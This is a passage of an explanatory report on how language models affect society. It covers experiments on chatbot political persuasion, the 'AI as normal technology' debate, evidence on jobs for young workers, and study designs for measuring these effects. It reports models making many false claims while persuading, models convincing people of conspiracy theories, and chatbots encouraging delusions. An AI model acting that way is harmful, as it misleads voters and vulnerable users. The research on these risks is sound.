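Researchers disagree about which kind of post-training makes models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that training models to imitate successful conversations had almost no effect. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found that training on persuasive arguments increased persuasiveness by 0.30 standard deviations, but that a further stage, which taught the model to prefer the stronger of two arguments, added nothing. They used a small Llama model that they had first trained on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing, so the result may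 not apply to ordinary chatbots. In the same experiment, GPT-4's texts were no more persuasive than neutral ones. This differs from the results of the larger studies and could be due to chance, since the experiment had 835 people split into five groups.

### More facts, more of them wrong

Instructing models to use facts and evidence made them more persuasive than instructing them to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Among the companies' own models, the number of claims accounted for 75 percent of the variation in persuasive effect.

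The models that made the most claims also got more of them wrong. Overall, 81 percent of claims were accurate, according to an automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers. When the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to argue from facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. OpenAI's newer post-training made GPT-4o more persuasive but lowered its accuracy by about 13 percentage points.

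Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 15.9 points with every method combined, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. A chatbot set up this way made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30 percent of them, or nearly seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one in the average conversation.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of saying a great deal quickly. If so, a developer could in principle remove them without making the model less persuasive, and progress may help with that. Among models with identical post-training, the larger ones were more accurate. But in one experiment GPT-4.5 got more than 30 percent of its claims wrong, about 13 percentage points more than the much older GPT-3.5.

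Models may also make more errors when arguing for one political side. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports a study of voters by Lin and colleagues in which models arguing for right-wing candidates made more false statements than those arguing for left-wing ones.

### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with advertisements, which campaigns already use to persuade people. They ran two experiments in August and November 2025 with 19,145 participants and seven models. They measured the share of people who supported a policy, so their percentages aren't comparable with shifts on the 0–100 scale.

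Talking to a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by 20 percentage points, while a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 for chatbots and 5.9 for an advertisement, though the researchers had to adapt the second figure from an earlier study because a fault had blanked out the video. The comparison is useful to a campaign deciding what to buy, but less useful for judging which argues better, since a conversation of seven turns takes up far more of a voter's attention than a short video.

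Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in capability have made models substantially more persuasive, but their own ranking only partly supports this. In November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 with 15.6, Gemini 3 with 14.7 and Grok 4 with 11.8. Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four even though it had scored roughly twice as high as OpenAI's earlier o3 model on a hard test of expert knowledge.

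Grok 4 took part in both experiments, so it can serve as a baseline for comparing model generations. Claude's lead over it grew from about 3 points with Sonnet 4 to 7 with Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's models went from level with Grok to about 4 points ahead. One would expect this pattern if newer models are more persuasive, but the changes are small enough to be due to chance. The experiments also differed in design, since only the second always had the chatbot argue against the participant's existing view.

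The instruction to argue from facts had mixed results here. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0, so a campaign can't assume that the best method for one model will suit another. Conversations that urged people to do something, such as call their representative, were more persuasive than others, but conversations full of sources and numbers were not. A chatbot may make such suggestions mainly to people it is already persuading, so the suggestions could be a result of persuasion rather than a cause.

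### Debaters, canvassers and a faster typist

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would surpass people at persuasion well before it surpassed them in general intelligence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested models against unusually persuasive people. Their 6,923 participants discussed a British policy question or a donation to charity with either a person or a model, without being told which.

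The human side included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy questions, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The human side also included canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically already held about 10,000 conversations each.

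| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after further coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI and look up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. No human persuader reliably did better than the models' average.

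Much of the AI's advantage comes from speed. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the models write at about the debaters' speed and length, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. So the models don't appear to have special insight into human weakness. But a model that can match coached champions at human speed and length is already a very good advocate, which GPT-2 would not have been at any speed.

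Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. Voters therefore can't be relied on to discount an inaccurate model's claims.

AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a canvasser increased it by 7 pence. These sums are small, and persuading someone to change their vote or donate monthly may be harder.

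All of this took place in writing, between strangers, with paid participants. The canvassers couldn't use their voices or faces, and nobody could paste in prepared answers. A friend or family doctor, whom the listener already trusts, might be more persuasive than anyone in the table.

### How long does it last?

Most of the persuasive effect wears off. A month after the first of the British experiments on conversation, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants from the contest with human experts after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which they could no longer distinguish from zero. The charity conversations had no detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

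This eases the worry that a single conversation can permanently change someone's beliefs, but it is less reassuring about elections, where a change of opinion only has to last until polling day. The experiments did not test whether weekly conversations would renew the effect or whether people would grow tired of them.

Persuasion can also do good. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in Science in 2024 that conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and they tracked the effect for two months. This counts against the view that evidence doesn't change the minds of committed believers. In contrast to the delusional spirals described earlier, a model can argue a person out of a false belief when instructed to.

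In a 2026 paper, Costello and colleagues reported that language models can also effectively convince people to believe conspiracy theories. The models' success at both debunking and promoting these theories makes sense if people respond to plentiful, confident information and can't easily check it. A more capable model would then be better at both, and which it did would depend on its instructions and its developer's safeguards.

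### What is known about elections

Chatbots can shift how people say they will vote. Lin and colleagues tested 12 models on voters in three elections, and Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* describes a measurable effect on voters' choices. However, these were experiments in which researchers brought the voters and chatbots together.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to hold text conversations with voters. These include a case study by the company Convos of its work in a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. OpenAI had earlier confirmed that several governments used its models for covert operations. Such reports establish that people are trying to influence voters this way, but not how many voters replied or changed their vote. Convos also has reason to describe its own work favorably.

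Persuasion by language models could matter in very close elections. Suppose a campaign uses them to talk to 2 percent of voters and persuades one in twenty of those voters to switch from the rival candidate. That moves 0.1 percent of the vote and changes the margin by 0.2 points, since each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. Most elections aren't that close, though some are. If the rival campaign uses the same tools equally well, the two efforts roughly cancel.

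### Why reach matters more than skill

The 2 percent is the weakest assumption in that example. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people will talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long without being paid. Participants in the earlier British experiments could leave after two turns without losing pay but stayed for seven on average, so people may not mind such conversations once they have started. But these participants had signed up for a survey. Outside surveys, many voters avoid politics altogether, and others choose sources they already agree with. Labeling the chatbot as AI may not put them off, since messages marked as written by AI have proved no less persuasive.

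Hackenburg and colleagues point out that, across digital content, the number of people who see something varies far more than how persuasive it is. The audience can therefore matter more than the argument. Suppose a chatbot talks to 100,000 people in an electorate of 10 million and moves each of them by 10.6 points. Average opinion in the electorate then moves by

0.01 × 10.6 ≈ 0.11 points.

Ten times the training compute would raise this to about 0.12, compared with 0.21 from doubling the audience. The estimate for all the methods of persuasion combined was only 69 percent above the average chatbot, so they would have less effect than doubling the audience.

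A campaign may have a larger total effect with a less persuasive format if that format reaches more people. GPT-4o's written message had an effect of 6.1 points, compared with about 9 for its conversation. The message would have about the same total effect as the conversation if it reached 1.5 times as many people, and a social media post can reach thousands of times as many.

Reach therefore matters most for persuasion, followed by post-training and instructions, and model size matters much less. Capability still matters indirectly, because people use chatbots that are good at other things. More than a billion people already use them, some to ask about politics, and no campaign has to persuade them to start. A developer that decided which positions its chatbot would argue for could have more influence than a campaign with a more persuasive model and no audience. That influence could grow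 as improvements in coding or medical advice bring in more users, even if the model never gets better at arguing.

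## Adoption, jobs and social unrest

A persuasive chatbot changes few votes if hardly anyone talks to it, and a capable model changes few jobs until employers change how they work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for calm on the grounds that employers make those changes slowly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. A "normal" technology in their sense can still have large effects. In his conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution.

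### From a new model to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a technical advance to its social effects into stages. The examples come from Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find methods that give models new capabilities | Large language models |
| Innovation | Companies build products from them | A code editor with AI |
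| Early adoption | People learn to use the products | Individuals make simple apps |
| Adaptation | Organisations, habits and laws change | Software tailored to each user |

Benchmarks measure the invention stage. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law. Preparing a good court filing takes judgment, which is hard to mark automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor think that, in general, the tasks easiest to turn into a test are the least typical of professional work.

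Products then run into the capability-reliability gap, where a system can do a task but may not do it dependably enough for anyone to rely on it. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors already suspected. Closing such a gap takes experience in the real world, where mistakes can have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars needed more than two decades of careful trials.

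Adaptation can take the longest. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors brought little measurable gain in productivity. Factory owners who installed them saved little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. They would have had to make these changes even if the motors had been more powerful.

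Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. The Ezra Klein Show's interview with Narayanan, *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), takes its title from this distinction. A model may be capable of running a clinic, but it can't prescribe drugs or dismiss a nurse unless people give it the authority. Laws, contracts and professional rules can therefore limit what a model does, however capable it is.

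### How much a breakthrough should change the forecast

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answer misreadings of their essay "AI as Normal Technology." Some people had become more sympathetic to the essay because GPT-5 disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor call this strange, since the argument never assumed that progress would stall, and they add that a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt the argument either.

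An invented example shows how this works. Suppose upheaval within five years requires a sufficiently capable model, good products, wide adoption and reorganised workplaces. Someone gives the model a 50 percent chance, and gives the later stages, each assuming the ones before it, chances of 80, 50 and 20 percent. The chance of upheaval is then

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 4%.

If the model arrives tomorrow, the first factor rises to 100 percent and the chance of upheaval doubles to 8 percent, so upheaval is still unlikely. If the new model also makes it easier to reorganise workplaces, and the last factor rises from 20 to 60 percent, the chance becomes 24 percent. A breakthrough is therefore weak evidence of upheaval only if greater capability does little to speed up the later stages.

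A more reliable model removes some barriers to adoption, such as the effort of checking its work, so the guide's claim that better capabilities won't overcome the barriers is too strong. Other barriers remain. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with Rishi Bommasani, point out that people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

The guide argues more convincingly that social effects are harder to predict than capabilities. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario "AI 2027", published forecasts for 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the technical ones "eerily accurate" and the social ones mostly wrong, as Kokotajlo has conceded. They also note that few observers expected chatbots to encourage delusions, and that the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened by September 2025.

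### Does slow mean normal?

Olivia Helens's essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong in doubting that the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Helens objects to their inference that AI is normal because its adoption is slow. She argues that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and is little guide to the technology itself. A technology could take fifty years to spread and still change human life more than any before it.

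Helens also thinks they chose the wrong precedents. They had argued that generative AI might be spreading more slowly than the personal computer did, when measured by hours of use. She considers social media, search engines and smartphones better comparisons, and those spread within years rather than decades. Later user counts support her view. The guide emphasised that ChatGPT had grown only from 100 million to 200 million users in the year after its first two months, but by September 2026 OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users.

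Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to leave people without work, because when machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do. Helens asks where people would go if AI could think as well as they do and robots could do the physical work. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can come to cover the full range of human abilities. If it can, he thinks it is almost true by definition that no jobs remain. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that automation as broad as Narayanan himself expects would be highly abnormal.

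This is a serious objection to the claim that human labour will stay valuable in the long run. It is a weaker objection to the forecast for the next few years, because even if a model could do everything, employers would still have to hand the work over to it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reply that no AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. Helens counters that in chess, teams of a person and a computer could beat the best computers for years, but by about 2013 the person contributed nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as a special case because machines win there through speed. She replies that a lack of speed did not hold people back in proving theorems or in predicting the shapes of proteins, where accuracy rose from about 40 to about 90 percent. The mathematical results of 2026 strengthen her case.

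One of their predictions was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The charity experiment described earlier partly tested this, and people gave more when Claude tried to persuade them than when professional canvassers did. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a very mild sacrifice, but the result is some evidence against the prediction.

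### Have they changed their minds?

Narayanan and Kapoor still argue that human and organisational change limits the speed of social transformation more than AI capability does, though they have become more careful about one exception. They restate the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), published on November 10. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

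The exception is recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. The original essay barely discussed it. The guide dismissed it as a route to superintelligence, but conceded in a footnote that the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happened. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through self-improvement. By November, Kapoor and colleagues were founding an organisation, STABL, with measuring progress towards self-improvement as the first item on its research agenda. In their first test, they asked leading AI agents to do open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

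In an undated note, Narayanan still expects no sudden break even if AI can do every well-defined task in most office jobs, because people will do the ill-defined work in between. But he thinks AI improving AI with no people involved could upset the balance of control, and he suggests it as a target for regulation. This is a shift of emphasis, and it identifies a condition under which he would agree with critics.

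### How deeply people use AI at work

In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which implies that workers got about a quarter more done in an hour with AI than in an hour without it. By mid-2025, 46 percent of Americans in another survey used language models at work. At the end of that year, AI assisted with 5.7 percent of work tasks, according to the comparison of forecasts described earlier.

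The surveys measure different things, so their results can't be combined into a single series. They suggest that use has been widespread but light, and is becoming heavier. If tasks are treated as hours and the gain is still a quarter, a 5.7 percent share of use would raise productivity by about 1.4 percent, which is useful but too small to cause economic turmoil.

Business use kept growing in 2026. If growth continued at its recent pace, the amount of text passing through Google's interface for other companies' software would nearly quadruple in a year. But agents can use far more text than chatbots to do the same job, so the amount of text is a poor measure of how much work has changed. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) calls the way people are taking up the tools "boring".

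Software engineering is the best test of the thesis, since the models are strongest there and few regulations slow adoption. Narayanan reports that at many companies AI now writes nearly all the code. This change took a few years at most, which is hard to reconcile with an adoption lag of decades. However, the expected consequences have not followed. He finds that teams ship software moderately faster, that the benefit to users remains unclear, and that companies still need engineers.

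Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, explain this by dividing the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it. AI mostly speeds up the middle part. Suppose deciding and delivering each take 25 hours out of 100, and building takes 50. If AI makes building ten times faster, the project still takes

25 + 5 + 25 = 55 hours.

Even if writing code took no time, the total hours of engineering work would fall only by about half. But a company that needs 55 hours where it used to need 100 could still dismiss almost half its engineers. Whether it does depends on how much more software people want when it gets cheaper.

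### How cheaper work can create or destroy jobs

Language models replace people at some tasks and assist them with others, and most jobs include both kinds. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs without taking over the jobs. The time saved also makes the product cheaper, so customers may buy more of it. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent.

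If the hours needed per product fall to a fraction h of what they were, and the price falls in the same proportion, sales are multiplied by h to the power −ε. Total hours of work are multiplied by

h × h^(−ε) = h^(1 − ε).

For the software project, h is 0.55:

| Elasticity of demand | Change in software sold | Change in hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +35% | −26% |
| 1 | +82% | 0 |
| 1.5 | +145% | +35% |

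The same gain in capability can therefore cut work by a quarter in one industry and increase it by a third in another. In practice, prices would probably fall less than the hours required, because companies have other costs and may keep some of the savings as profit. That would make job losses more likely.

Companies that need fewer people rarely have to dismiss them. Suppose a firm with 100 programmers needs 26 percent fewer, and a tenth of its staff leave each year. If it hires nobody, it will have about 73 programmers after three years. Dismissals require severance pay, damage morale and remove people who know how the firm's systems work. A hiring freeze avoids all this, but it shuts out beginners, who then miss the practice that would have made them experts.

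### Who is losing work so far

The best-known evidence on beginners is Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (revised 2026). The three Stanford economists use payroll records from ADP, a company that handles wages for millions of American workers. They compare young people in AI-exposed occupations, those with many tasks that language models can do, with people of the same age in less exposed ones. (Exposure in this sense has nothing to do with the exposure in the formula for total harm.)

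By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. The gap had been about 15 percent in July 2025, according to 冷眸 (2026), *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job losses across the economy. Companies were hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace human work, while employment was flat or rising where they use it as an aid.

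The 19 percent is the fall in these young people's employment relative to that of their less exposed peers, not the share who lost their jobs. If their peers' employment had grown by 10 percent, theirs would have fallen by about 11 percent, since 1.10 × 0.81 ≈ 0.89. If their peers' employment had grown by 25 percent, theirs wouldn't have fallen.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive rather than causal. The gap shrinks when they control for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The November 2025 version reported a 16 percent decline after controlling for events that affect a whole firm, but 冷眸 writes that the results in the new version are more sensitive to how that adjustment is made. Still, the gap persists when they exclude technology firms, and exposure to rising interest rates,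 a popular rival explanation, doesn't account for it.

Unemployment figures look less worrying. Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, had feared that 2026 graduates might face the highest graduate unemployment in years. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked this with the US government's monthly household survey for June, July and August. Recent graduates' unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

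Both results can be right, because a graduate who can't find a programming job and sells phones instead adds to the gap in the payroll records but not to unemployment. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026), Anthropic's economists ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, based partly on what people use Claude for. They found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations, and tentative signs that young people were less likely to start jobs in them. Anthropic sells the technology, but these results agree with those of outside researchers.

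In 2023 and 2024, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3 percent of their time and had no significant effect on pay or hours. Between 3 and 7 percent of the time saved reached workers as higher pay, so pay rose by at most about 0.2 percent. Tech.co mistakenly reported the 3 to 7 percent as the rise in pay, which contradicts its own headline.

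In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) of Denmark's central bank compared employment at companies that first used AI in 2023 with each company's earlier trend. After two years, employment at these companies had fallen 6 percent further below trend than at non-adopters, and by late 2025 the difference was 11 percent. All of the difference came from reduced hiring at firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff. Employment in exposed occupations was 25 percent below trend, compared with 7 percent in other occupations. Wages did not respond to adoption.

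Humlum and Vestergaard's data end before most of that decline, and a survey of employed people is badly suited to detecting people whom firms never hired. The central bank's study is also limited because firms choose whether to adopt AI. A firm that expects a bad year may respond by both buying AI and stopping hiring, and its earlier hiring trend wouldn't reveal this.

The effect on the Danish economy as a whole has been very small. If shrinking adopters employed 3 percent of all workers, an 11 percent shortfall in their employment would lower total employment by about 0.3 percent, or not at all if the people they didn't hire found jobs elsewhere. Signe Krogstrup, one of the bank's governors, thinks many did, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026). She also said that "the transformation we expected from AI has begun".

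Larger companies may respond differently. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) used 154 million employment records from 41 countries and inferred from job advertisements which companies had adopted AI. The share of junior staff fell at those companies' foreign branches too, but mainly because the branches employed more senior people. If a branch with 30 juniors and 70 seniors hires 10 more seniors, its junior share falls from 30 to 27 percent, even though it still employs 30 juniors. Anyone who measures only the junior share could mistake this growth for displacement.

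The Budget Lab at Yale measures how quickly the mix of occupations in the whole economy is changing by calculating what share of workers would have to switch occupation to restore the mix of an earlier month. In October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, the mix was changing only slightly faster than it had in the early years of the internet, and part of the change had begun before ChatGPT. This method would detect a collapse in office work, but not a few hundred thousand young people taking different jobs from those they had trained for.

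The studies disagree mostly because they cover different groups of people. The effect is largest among beginners in exposed occupations, smaller across whole firms, and too small to see in national totals. It is still unclear whether AI caused all of the gap among beginners. None of these studies compares employers that use stronger models with employers that use weaker ones, but the gap widened by four points in eleven months, far more slowly than the models' capabilities grew.

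### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, while hiring stalled and the number of jobs fell by 6,000, according to HRD America. In December, Fortune reported that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month. Goldman also estimated that construction linked to data centres employed 319,000 more people than expected from the earlier trend.

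The 208,000 figure relies on the explanations given for job cuts, and companies have reasons to blame AI. In a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59 percent of American hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes, because it sounds better than financial trouble. Block, a payments company, blamed AI for 4,000 layoffs in February 2026, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap cited AI for about 1,000 layoffs in April after an activist investor had demanded savings. When Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, the press attributed the cuts to AI, but the chief executive denied it.

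Companies give a different account on official forms. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers who report mass layoffs whether AI played a part. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had ticked the box, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers included in the reports. Some employers may have had legal or public relations reasons to leave it blank, so the true share could be higher.

Workers' reports imply much higher job losses than either count. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in summer 2026, about 3 percent said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). That share of roughly 160 million workers would be nearly 5 million people, more than twenty times Goldman's count. But the estimate is based on only about 38 people's answers, and dismissed workers may not know why they lost their jobs. About 6 percent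 of those surveyed said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and 9 percent credited AI with a promotion.

All these counts also leave out people who were never hired, who seem to be the main group affected. Goldman's figure is therefore probably too high as a count of layoffs AI caused, and it is a poor measure of AI's total effect on jobs.

Some companies lay off staff because of what they expect AI to do rather than what it already does. In a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21 percent had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2 percent had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to use. These results count against the view that AI has social effects only after it is adopted. Executives who see a demonstration of a model may cut jobs years before the model can do them. If they overestimate the model they may have to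 rehire, but the people they dismissed will have lost income.

### Fear of job loss and the political reaction

Carlini's forecast of mass unemployment is one of many warnings the public has heard. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Surveys find widespread unease, even in countries with little sign of job losses. In a Danish survey reported in B.T.'s *Ekspert er optimistisk trods frygt for AI på arbejdsmarkedet* (2026), people were far more likely to expect AI to benefit companies than to benefit employees.

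In the Annenberg surveys described earlier, general views of AI stayed stable while opposition to nearby data centres rose. If job losses were driving opinion, general views should have worsened as the gap for young Americans widened. Data centres are also an odd target for people angry about lost work, since building them creates local jobs. Neighbours may be worried about electricity bills, water and noise, or they may object because a data centre is the only part of the AI industry that needs their permission.

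Lawmakers have also proposed bans in response to what AI may become. The present unemployment rate would give them little reason to do so. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which according to Reason would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced systems. It has not become law. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, the process Narayanan singles out for regulation.

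So far the political reaction has followed fear more closely than measured job losses. The fear isn't necessarily irrational, because a student choosing a profession has to think about the labour market of 2030. The reaction does not amount to unrest, since answering a survey or objecting to a building permit is much milder than a general strike. No study has yet established whether places or occupations that lose more work to AI also protest more. The losses are concentrated among young people who were never hired, so they have no shared workplace where they could gather to protest.

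Political opposition can also lengthen the adoption lag. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change can buy time to prepare, but they object when the goal becomes protecting existing arrangements, as with bans on AI legal advice. Such a ban protects lawyers' jobs but leaves people who can't afford a lawyer without help. Politicians who fear job losses may therefore delay them, along with some of the benefits, while executives who expect the same losses cause them to happen sooner.

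## Evidence that would settle the disagreement

Employers and lawmakers act on forecasts partly because hardly anyone has measured how improvements to a model affect people. Most trials hold the model fixed and compare people who use a chatbot with people who don't, or a flattering version with a neutral one. If such a trial finds that students who use a chatbot score 5 points lower on a later test, it can't show whether the next model would lower scores by only 3 points, which would mean progress is helping, or by 8, which would mean it is doing harm.

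### Results about models that few people still use

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 medical publications. In early 2023, studies were published an average of about 4 months after the release of the newest model they named. By mid-2026, the average delay was 18 months. The median randomised trial tested a 21-month-old model. For preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, the figure was 3 months.

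Sixty-two percent of the trials tested a model family whose developer no longer updated it, compared with 16 percent of preprints. Trials of families still in development were about as up to date as other studies of such families. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that researchers' choice of model matters more than how long a trial takes. That is encouraging because researchers can easily choose differently, but only 22 trials tested a current family.

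Faster peer review wouldn't help much either. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) looked at 1,845 comparisons of language models from many fields. Among journal articles published after the release of a successor to the newest model they covered, 81 percent reached the journal when that successor was already out.

An old result is still useful for comparing generations of models if the researchers recorded which model they tested. Half of the medical trials didn't specify the version. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model during the trial. This would keep the results current, but the researchers would have to track who had which version and when, to tell which one caused an effect.

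Benchmark results come out within days of a model's release, but they measure only the model's replies. Nobody knows how many fewer people become ill when a model's rate of delusional replies drops from 50 to 16 percent.

### Giving people older and newer models at random

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) comes closest to the study design needed to settle the dispute. Merali randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of 13 language models or none. They then did tasks from their professions, such as revising a report, that took about 26 minutes on average. Each year of model progress cut the time by about 8 percent, or two minutes of a 25-minute task, though the result was barely statistically significant.

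Experts also graded the work. Models trained with more computing power did better when working alone. People with a model did better than people without one, but no better with a strong model than with a weak one. Merali suggests that people stopped once the work was good enough. Test scores can therefore rise a lot without changing what people produce with a model's help.

The same design would have to run for months to test for social effects. Researchers could give several thousand people an app with the same name, memory and layout, and vary only the model behind it. At the end they would measure loneliness, performance without AI, and whether people had found or lost work.

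Even this wouldn't isolate capability, because a newer model has usually had different post-training as well. Four groups would solve the problem. Here are invented scores for emotional dependence on the chatbot:

| | Neutral post-training | Warm post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Stronger model | 2.9 | 3.9 |

In this example, greater capability lowers dependence by 0.1 points after neutral training and raises it by 0.5 after warm training. Each side would then be right about one type of product. Researchers can build the neutral and warm versions from openly available models, which would also remain available throughout the trial.

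Participants could spoil the trial by opening another chatbot on their phones. Some of those with the weaker model would get bored and leave, and the ones who stayed might be unusually patient. An ethics board would be unlikely to let researchers give people prone to delusions a model known to encourage delusions, so the trial would miss the users at greatest risk.

### Releasing a model in some places first

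Companies often launch a product in some countries before others. Researchers can then compare how much an outcome changed in each:

effect = (after − before, where people got the product) − (after − before, where they didn't)

The subtraction removes whatever affects both places equally, such as a worldwide recession.

*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) applies this method to Change.org, which gave people in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before Australians got it. The tool changed how people wrote petitions but not how the petitions fared. A study of the texts alone would have overstated the tool's importance.

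A comparison between countries that receive a release at different times can mislead if an event such as an election happens in only one of them, or if the gap between releases is shorter than the effect takes to appear. According to SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026), OpenAI began releasing ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026, and scheduled the last market, Australia, for September 8. That three-week gap might be long enough to detect a change in how late teenagers chat at night, but not a change in depression or exam results. The release also changed safeguards rather than capability, so it would not show the effects of more capable models.

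A company could run a much better experiment by choosing at random which users get a new model six months late. It may be reluctant to, because users who have to wait can switch to a competitor.

### What the loss of GPT-4o can show

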